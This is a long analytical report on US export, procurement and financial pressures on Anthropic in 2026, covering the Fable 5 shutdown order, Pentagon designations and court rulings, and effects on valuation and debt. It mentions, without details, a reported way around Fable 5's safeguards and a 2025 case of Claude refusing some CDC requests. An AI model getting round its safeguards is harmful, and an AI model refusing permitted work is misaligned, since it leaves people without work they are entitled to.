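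It is also unclear what item the order controlled. The law defines technology partly by what it is needed for, such as developing or using another product, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick didn't identify any such product. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary for using controlled hacking tools. Users do receive those answers, which supports the theory, but the order covered the models as a whole, including their answers on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

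Commerce's hardest task is to show that access to a model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control such access.

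A similar objection applies to the deemed-export rule, which covers only releases of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the underlying technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code.

Commerce's best counterargument may be that a model's answers give away some of its technology if a rival can collect them to copy much of the model's ability, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exclude ordinary software's object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This is a good legal argument, but distillation may give away more in practice, given the millions of exchanges that Chinese developers have had with Claude, and Congress could reasonably decide to treat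 it differently.

Commerce would have a much stronger case for the part of the order that controls Anthropic's foreign staff's access to the weights, because those staff could see or copy the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority plausible, but he wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown knew which provisions Lutnick had cited, and both were more doubtful. Harvard Law Review also considered whether the Treasury could have used its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services. It found the legal basis for that even weaker, partly because the sanctions law protects "informational materials".

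Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order on June 23. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so no judge ruled on the order.

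Anthropic itself never sued over the order. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in under three weeks by cooperating, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. The disadvantage is that Commerce never had to defend its powers in court and can use them again.

### The effect on customers, staff and revenue

Every customer lost access to the two models, whatever their nationality. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but did not say how many had used it in the three days before the shutdown. Most users could go back to Opus 4.8, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find and redirect every system that called it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in the UK had been piloting Fable 5.

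Customers also got back a slightly worse product. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Anthropic hasn't published the false-alarm rate. If programmers who pay for the newest model often get the older one, they may decide the newest isn't worth the price, which could cost the company more than the shutdown did.

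Foreign employees could not use either model for two weeks, and could not use Fable 5 for a few days after that. Anthropic has not disclosed how many people this affected or how much research it delayed. Senior technical staff also spent part of those weeks meeting with officials, almost daily at first.

No public figure shows how much revenue Anthropic lost. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), or about $127 million a day on average. If the shutdown reduced sales by 5% over the last 18 days of June, the loss would be about $115 million, or 1% of the quarter's revenue. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure could well be lower because customers had hardly begun to depend on Fable 5. Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in at least six quarters.

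Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but the June order is not an obvious cause. TheZvi mentions other possible causes, namely disappointing models, strong competition from OpenAI, Fable's data-retention rule and possibly the time of year. Some customers may have become reluctant to rely on Anthropic after June, but nobody has separated that effect from the others. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that similar government actions could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

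The government has also left important parts of the settlement unexplained. Axios reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met officials' concerns. The new classifier presumably helped, but it addressed only one technique, which Anthropic had argued all along was minor. Commerce has not published a test that another developer could use to check whether its own safeguards are good enough.

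### Lessons for other developers

The case shows that the government can take an AI product off the market within hours, because customers don't have their own copies of the model. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their emergency plans. Developers can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model in service, which worked fairly well in June because Commerce's order did not cover Opus 4.8. An order against all of a developer's models would be far more damaging.

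A rule about nationality can also lead a developer to block everyone, because it may not know who its users are. R Street points out that a typical user signs up with little more than an email address, and that a virtual private network can hide where they are. Many people also reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export duties may extend to these indirect users, whom the developer may know nothing about. A developer that admits a foreigner by mistake may face criminal charges, a far more serious risk than losing the subscription of an American it wrongly blocks. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and little choice but to block everybody.

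In his letter of June 26, Lutnick approved whole organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic didn't have to establish anyone's citizenship. This approach would work for a model with a hundred institutional customers, but hardly for one with millions of individual users.

The terms for releasing one model can also apply to later ones. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on releases of the "Covered Models", meaning Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Four days later his wording also covered future models. No end date or penalty for failing to cooperate has become public. The promise to "work diligently" doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait for permission, but an official who wanted more time could say that the company had broken it.

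On the same day, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These promises go further than the June 2 order, which covers only hacking. The compute will come from capacity that Anthropic could otherwise sell or use for training.

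Other developers have made no such agreement over this order. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary route.

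## Exclusion from government purchasing

A government can also restrict a developer by refusing to buy from it. Government contracts brought in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, but a supply-chain-risk designation also limits what private companies may use when they work for the military. In March 2026 the Defense Department gave Anthropic two such designations, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. A California court struck one down in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and it remains in force while Anthropic asks for a rehearing. There is little public evidence of lost sales, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

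### How a designation reaches private companies

The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop buying from a supplier, according to Lawfare. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract and buy elsewhere, and the president can tell every agency to stop using a product. To bar a company from federal contracts generally, the government normally has to give it notice and a chance to respond.

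Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to make his designation of Anthropic. Congress passed the older one, known as section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks with malware on a USB drive. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to designations under the two laws go to different courts, which is why Anthropic had to sue twice.

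| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

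National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how the FASCSA designation reaches a private company:

1. The defence secretary finds that the product is a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
2. The department orders its offices to remove the product, in this case within 180 days, and forbids contractors to use it in the department's work.
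3. Contracting officers apply the ban through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, or change existing contracts to name Anthropic.
4. The contractor looks for the product in its own systems and may have to certify that it doesn't use it.

The clause bars contractors from supplying or using the product "as part of the performance of the contract". An aircraft maker therefore couldn't use Claude to write software for a fighter jet, but could still use it to design seats for an airliner. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also recognised that contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

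Some cases are harder, such as when a contractor's accounting system runs on Claude or its whole staff uses a program with Claude built in. According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to remove every Anthropic product. A ban on military use can therefore reduce Anthropic's civilian sales, even though the law does not restrict them.

### The break with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

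That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He thought mass surveillance was dangerous because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

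On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

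The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". His post went much further than either designation. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to the military and supplies Anthropic with computing capacity. Read literally, the post would have made Amazon choose between the two customers, and Anthropic could have lost that capacity.

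The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the civilian agencies that cut off Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next day his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the section 3252 designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Why the courts disagreed

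In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. In August she ruled on all three, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written that its risk level rose partly because it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting.

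The designation also failed under the statute. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The department had also skipped required steps. It gave Congress no discussion of milder measures. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

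The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation, and much of its decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent, as "sabotage" does. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, even if the company does so "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

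Katsas accepted that the department could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. Because officials had a legitimate need to act quickly, they could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. He also found that the contract dispute had prompted them to act, rather than the company's public advocacy, which they had tolerated for years.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and similar threats.

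The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict on why officials acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin's, since it listed the company's public statements among his reasons. The contract dispute and the public statements probably both played a part. The dispute is a good explanation for why the Pentagon dropped Claude but a poor one for why the Treasury had to. Only Lin had to rule on the order that applied to the Treasury.

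On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as binding until something changes.

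### Who controls a tool the military buys

The department argues that elected officials and commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a software supplier shouldn't add its own rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical tool, because commanders then can't be sure what the tool will do. Joel Thayer's group, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, and he filed a brief on the administration's side.

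Officials pointed to a few incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, it is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, because a commander would not want to make that call during a battle.

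Anthropic says it has no control over Claude once the military has installed it. It can't see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The department tests each new version and decides whether to use it. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and now says it fears that Anthropic could hide limits in a future model.

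Katsas's worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" is more reasonable than the first fear, since no set of tests can cover every situation in a war. But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, so under Katsas's reading of "manipulate" the department could probably designate any of them. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

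The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, which is not hostile to the administration, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development and offensive cyber operations. If so, the disagreement was narrower than Michael suggested.

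### Predicted and actual losses

The July 2025 Pentagon agreement could pay Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company expected to lose far more revenue from other customers. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the expected loss was at least 20 times what the agreement could pay in an average year.

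These forecasts came from a company asking a court for help. The best-documented actual loss is much smaller. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the loss shows the effect spreading beyond defence.

More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, but Lin's order gives no total. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

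The government replied that Anthropic was plainly thriving. Its revenue was growing fast, and Katsas noted a reported valuation of over $900 billion. Lin gave such evidence little weight because her March injunction had blocked the broadest measures. She was right about those measures, which were in effect for only about a month, but the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could therefore evidently grow very fast under the narrower ban. It might have grown faster without any ban, unless waiting customers took up the capacity that contractors no longer used.

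Anthropic can't recover any revenue it has lost, even if it ultimately wins. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit treated this financial harm as irreparable because the government can't be made to pay damages for it. The court still refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

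### The replacement suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The timing suggests the department already had a replacement ready. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so suppliers that have signed since then have presumably accepted the term Anthropic refused.

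OpenAI may have obtained a concession in return. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct rival on the day Anthropic lost the business, so his description doesn't establish how much the layer restricts. If it restricts lawful uses, the department gave OpenAI some of what it had denied Anthropic; otherwise, OpenAI won the work by accepting the department's terms.

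Replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying Mythos. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

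The government's own business is worth only a modest amount to a rival, since even $200 million over two years is little money for a frontier developer. Business from its contractors is probably worth more. The trade associations warned that some members would have to re-engineer the products they sell to the government to keep their military contracts. A company that has paid to rebuild a product around another model has little reason to switch back, even if Anthropic wins its appeal.

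## How government restrictions affect private investment and borrowing

Investors in a frontier developer are mostly paying for profits that may be ten years away. A restriction that stops sales for a few weeks barely reduces those profits, but one that makes investors permanently doubt them can greatly lower the developer's value. There is little evidence that a restriction has caused such lasting doubt. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, less than three months after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, and the lenders who are wary of the company mainly cite its compute bills.

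### From lost sales to a lower valuation

A restriction can stop a developer's sales, as the June order did, or add costs, such as staff and computing for government tests. It can slow growth if customers turn to suppliers that seem safer. It can also raise the required return, which is the yearly return investors demand before they will put money into something risky. A standard formula shows how these effects compare:

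$$V = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

Here *V* is the company's value, *C* is the cash it will have left over for investors next year, *r* is the return investors require, and *g* is the rate at which the cash grows every year after that.

A company might expect $100 million in cash flow next year, growing at 8% a year. If investors require a 12% return, the company is worth $100 million divided by 0.04 (12% minus 8%), or $2.5 billion. If they require 13%, it is worth $2 billion, a fifth less.

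If the required return instead stays at 12% but the government halts all of the company's sales for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, the company loses about 5% of a year's sales, or $20 million. Even if its costs don't fall, that loss is less than 1% of its value. An extra percentage point on the required return reduces the company's value by 25 times as much. The June order was milder than this example because it covered only two models, so the 5% applied only to their sales.

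An order against one company may not justify a higher required return. According to finance textbooks, investors can protect themselves against one company's misfortunes by owning shares in many, so they should demand extra return only for risks that affect the whole market. On this view, an investor who fears a ban should lower the cash flow forecast instead, which can reduce the company's estimated value by a similar amount. If there were a 1% chance every year that the government would close the company for good, its value would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.95 billion.

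### Valuing a developer that makes losses

The formula works for a mature company with steady profits, which frontier developers are not. Their cash flow next year may be negative, in which case the formula gives a negative value. It also gives a meaningless result when growth exceeds the required return, as Anthropic's did when its revenue rose 45% in one quarter. Even when the result is usable, small changes in the inputs can change it greatly. If growth in the example were 11% instead of 8%, the same increase in the required return would halve the company's value.

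Analysts therefore forecast a young company's finances year by year and use the formula only for the years after growth settles. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for valuing companies, valued Anthropic this way at $1.475 trillion in October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* lists his main assumptions: $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, a required return of 9.74%, and an operating margin of 27.5% after "regulatory drag". Financial Express reports that he calculated a margin of 32.5% from the mix of cheap and premium models. The difference suggests he expects regulation to cost Anthropic about five cents per dollar of revenue, or $50 billion a year by 2036.

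That is far more than any restriction has visibly cost Anthropic so far, and it is a judgement about the future, not a measurement. Damodaran later lowered his valuation by roughly $100 billion because of higher compute costs and greater regulatory drag, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The cut combines both reasons, so regulation's share is unknown.

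His scenarios also show how much else is uncertain. Anthropic is worth $4.04 trillion in the best scenario and doesn't survive in the worst, where revenue reaches only $200 billion and computing stays expensive. The best scenario has no regulatory drag, but its higher revenue and cheaper computing probably account for most of the difference.

Readers who sent Damodaran their own estimates valued the company at closer to $1 trillion, and many thought his required return was too low. According to NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'*, he replied that critics should challenge his assumptions about the business instead of arbitrarily raising the required return. His advice is also good for investors worried about another order like the one in June. They are less likely to exaggerate or ignore the danger if they have to estimate how often such orders will come, how long they will last and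 which sales they will stop.

### Bills that continue when sales stop

Compute commitments make any interruption in sales more harmful because the developer must pay them regardless. A developer with $100 billion in yearly sales and $90 billion in costs would lose about $4.9 billion in revenue if an order stopped all its sales for 18 days. If half of its costs fell in line with sales, it would save $2.2 billion, and its profit for the year would drop from $10 billion to $7.3 billion. If it owed all of its costs regardless, profit would drop to $5.1 billion. It could use the idle machines to train its next model, but that would not bring in revenue during the interruption.

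Anthropic is closer to the second case. Reuters saw a draft of its prospectus in September, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. For about 80% of this, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. The later figure of $895.4 billion includes further contracts and runs to 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

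When Anthropic's spending commitments fall due matters more than their total. Nearly $70 billion is due within 12 months and about $447.5 billion by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year. If a restriction merely stopped that revenue from growing, the next year's commitments would use up all of it.

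Anthropic has few ways to get out of these contracts. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. It can cancel its $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, so a government ban on Claude would not be grounds to cancel. Anthropic can leave most of its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI with 90 days' notice, which would help in a long ban but not in one of 18 days. xAI can leave on the same terms, and PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

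One of Anthropic's financing deals becomes more expensive if revenue falls short. The company can pay some of the rent on its chips by issuing the chipmaker Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, getting $100 worth of shares for every $85 it was owed, at the expense of the other shareholders. Two models going off sale for 18 days would probably not trigger these terms, but a long ban on all of Anthropic's models could, just when the company most needed to borrow.

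Anthropic has time to deal with a setback. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines, enough to cover about two years of the payments coming due. An interruption like the one in June would use little of that. The danger is a restriction that lasts, or one that leads investors to stop supplying money before the larger bills are due.

### The private rounds of spring 2026

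OpenAI and Anthropic both raised large sums from private investors. OpenAI's March round valued it at $852 billion, and Anthropic's May round valued it at $965 billion including the new money, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $65 billion in May | $122 billion in March |
| Valuation after the round | $965 billion | $852 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 6.7% | 14.3% |
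| Infrastructure plans | $895.4 billion of commitments through 2045 | Includes the $500 billion Stargate project, whose costs partners are to share |
| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | Put off until 2027 |

Lower valuations make it more expensive to raise equity. If investors had valued Anthropic a fifth lower, at $772 billion, the company would have had to sell an 8.4% stake to raise the same $65 billion. Existing shareholders would have given up an extra 1.7 percentage points of ownership.

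The designations evidently didn't deter investors. But $15 billion of the $65 billion came from large cloud companies that had already promised to invest, according to the announcement published by GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. The remaining $50 billion is better evidence of what investors thought in May, though it doesn't show what they would have paid if Anthropic had never quarrelled with the Pentagon.

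Both rounds closed before June's order against Anthropic and delay to GPT-5.6, so they can't show how investors reacted to either event. OpenAI is exposed to some of the same risks as Anthropic. Both companies have large obligations and little free cash flow, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. The payments company Ramp found that the top 1% of customers provide 80% of business revenue at each company, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Said to Postpone IPO to Just Before Midterms* (2026) reports. A restriction that affected only those customers could therefore greatly reduce either company's revenue. OpenAI will also need private investors for longer because it has moved its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

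### Trading around June 12

Anthropic's shares were not yet on a stock exchange when the order arrived, but traders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, could bet on their expected price using contracts that pay out in cash. Datawallet's *How to Trade Tokenized Anthropic Futures (Pre-IPO)* explains that no shares change hands and that traders can borrow to make their bets up to three times larger.

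The Hyperliquid contract fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on June 13, the day after the order, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). The drop was larger than a single 18-day interruption would justify, which makes sense because nobody yet knew how long the ban would last. But all open contracts together were worth only about $8.6 million, less than a thousandth of 1% of Anthropic's valuation in May, so a handful of traders could have moved the price. The contract had also traded above $1,800 after the launch of Fable 5, and had apparently already slipped to about $1,690 before that day's fall.

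Later prices are also hard to interpret. Coinbase opened a similar contract on June 22 at about $1,728, higher than the price on Hyperliquid nine days earlier, although the order was still in force. Its price then fell about 7% within a day. Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?* reports that a third contract, on Binance, dropped to a record low at the same time, with no new restriction to explain it. Coinbase warned that its price could be 25% above or below the price at listing.

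Such markets reacted much less to the June order than to Anthropic's announcement in May that it would not recognise unauthorised transfers of its shares. Tokens supposedly backed by real shares fell 40% to 50% within a week of that announcement.

### Amazon as investor, supplier and rival

Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the June order, even though Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Amazon had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon also sells Anthropic computing capacity, resells its models and develops competing ones.

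Two analysts quoted by Roytburg were suspicious of Amazon's motives. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, said that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a research firm, thought that Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models and so had little to fear if the leader suffered a setback. The innocent explanation is that Amazon's researchers were alarmed by what they found. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic before it told the White House, which would fit that explanation better.

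Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic makes sabotage look unlikely. Anthropic owed it $110 billion for computing regardless of use, so Amazon had little to lose as a supplier from a short shutdown, and little to gain. A longer shutdown could have damaged Amazon's investment and made the $110 billion harder to collect. Amazon might have sold more of its own models, but those sales would have had to be enormous to offset such losses.

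Other investors still have reason to care about these overlapping roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know a lot about Anthropic's operations, and Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Amazon's chief executive could also call the treasury secretary about a weakness in a model, while an ordinary shareholder who found one would have trouble getting the secretary's attention.

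Anthropic's suppliers are also becoming its lenders. Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Some of this money depends on purchases. Amazon's accounts include a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and ends 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a restriction left Anthropic unable to pay, these companies would lose a major customer and have a bad loan at the same time, and they might be unwilling to lend more when Anthropic needed help.

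### Foreign money

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. If the business has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, the committee can also review a small stake that comes with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. It usually cannot review an investment by a fund that only provides money.

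Export controls help determine which technologies the investment rules treat as critical. Commerce based part of the June order on a law about emerging technologies, and technology controlled under that law counts as critical. A lasting control on frontier models could therefore require some foreign investors to notify the committee before buying more than a passive stake. It is unclear whether the June order had this effect, and Commerce withdrew it before the question had to be settled.

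Some sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of governments, must also notify the committee if they acquire 25% or more of the votes in such a business. This rule hardly matters in practice for Anthropic, because a quarter of the company would have cost about $240 billion at the May valuation. Security status is more likely to limit what a fund may know and influence than how much it may invest. But a fund that can't see technical information has more trouble judging what it is buying, so it may offer a lower price or invest elsewhere.

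Anthropic still raised money from sovereign investors after the March designations. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, and Temasek, owned by Singapore's government, joined its May round. Their participation doesn't rule out an effect, since the committee keeps its cases confidential and funds rarely announce investments they abandon.

### What lenders charge

Unlike shareholders, lenders don't get any of the extra profit if a developer becomes enormously valuable, so they care about security restrictions mainly because of how they affect its ability to repay its debts. As GlobalCapital puts it, a high share price reassures lenders, but a company can't use it to repay debt.

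In September, three months after the order, banks led by Morgan Stanley gave Anthropic the $15 billion credit line it had been planning as part of its listing. The five-year line replaced one of only about $3 billion. The banks evidently didn't consider Anthropic too risky to lend to, but they weren't impartial, because Morgan Stanley was also one of its closest advisers on the listing. The interest rate is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if Anthropic has an A credit rating and 1.25 points above it if Anthropic has the lowest investment-grade rating, a difference of only $75 million a year if it borrows the full $15 billion.

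The rating matters much more for Anthropic's access to other lenders. Many pension funds and insurers can't buy junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the American junk-bond market at about $1.7 trillion. Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, and large bond managers expect similar ratings from the three main agencies.

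Chip leases give the best indication of what lenders charge for the risk that Anthropic won't pay. In these deals, a separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the rent to repay its senior lenders first and its junior lenders afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that in one deal the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never lend much more than the value of the chips they could seize. Broadcom supports the senior loans, while the junior lenders rely on Anthropic to pay.

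In the first deal, worth $35 billion, junior lenders received 8.5% and senior lenders 5.75%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. The 2.75-percentage-point gap reflects every reason Anthropic might fail to pay, from poor models to weak demand, so a possible government ban can account for only part of it.

CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports that the junior loans in October's $63 billion deal yielded more than 10%. Lenders had plenty of reasons besides the June order to want a higher yield. Anthropic's commitments had grown enormously, the October deal had about four times as much junior debt to sell as the earlier one, and KBRA had made its June assessment without details of the $42 billion in notes to Broadcom. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told reporters that the rating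 would depend on Anthropic's payment schedule, its short history and its circular relationships with suppliers, but didn't mention government restrictions.

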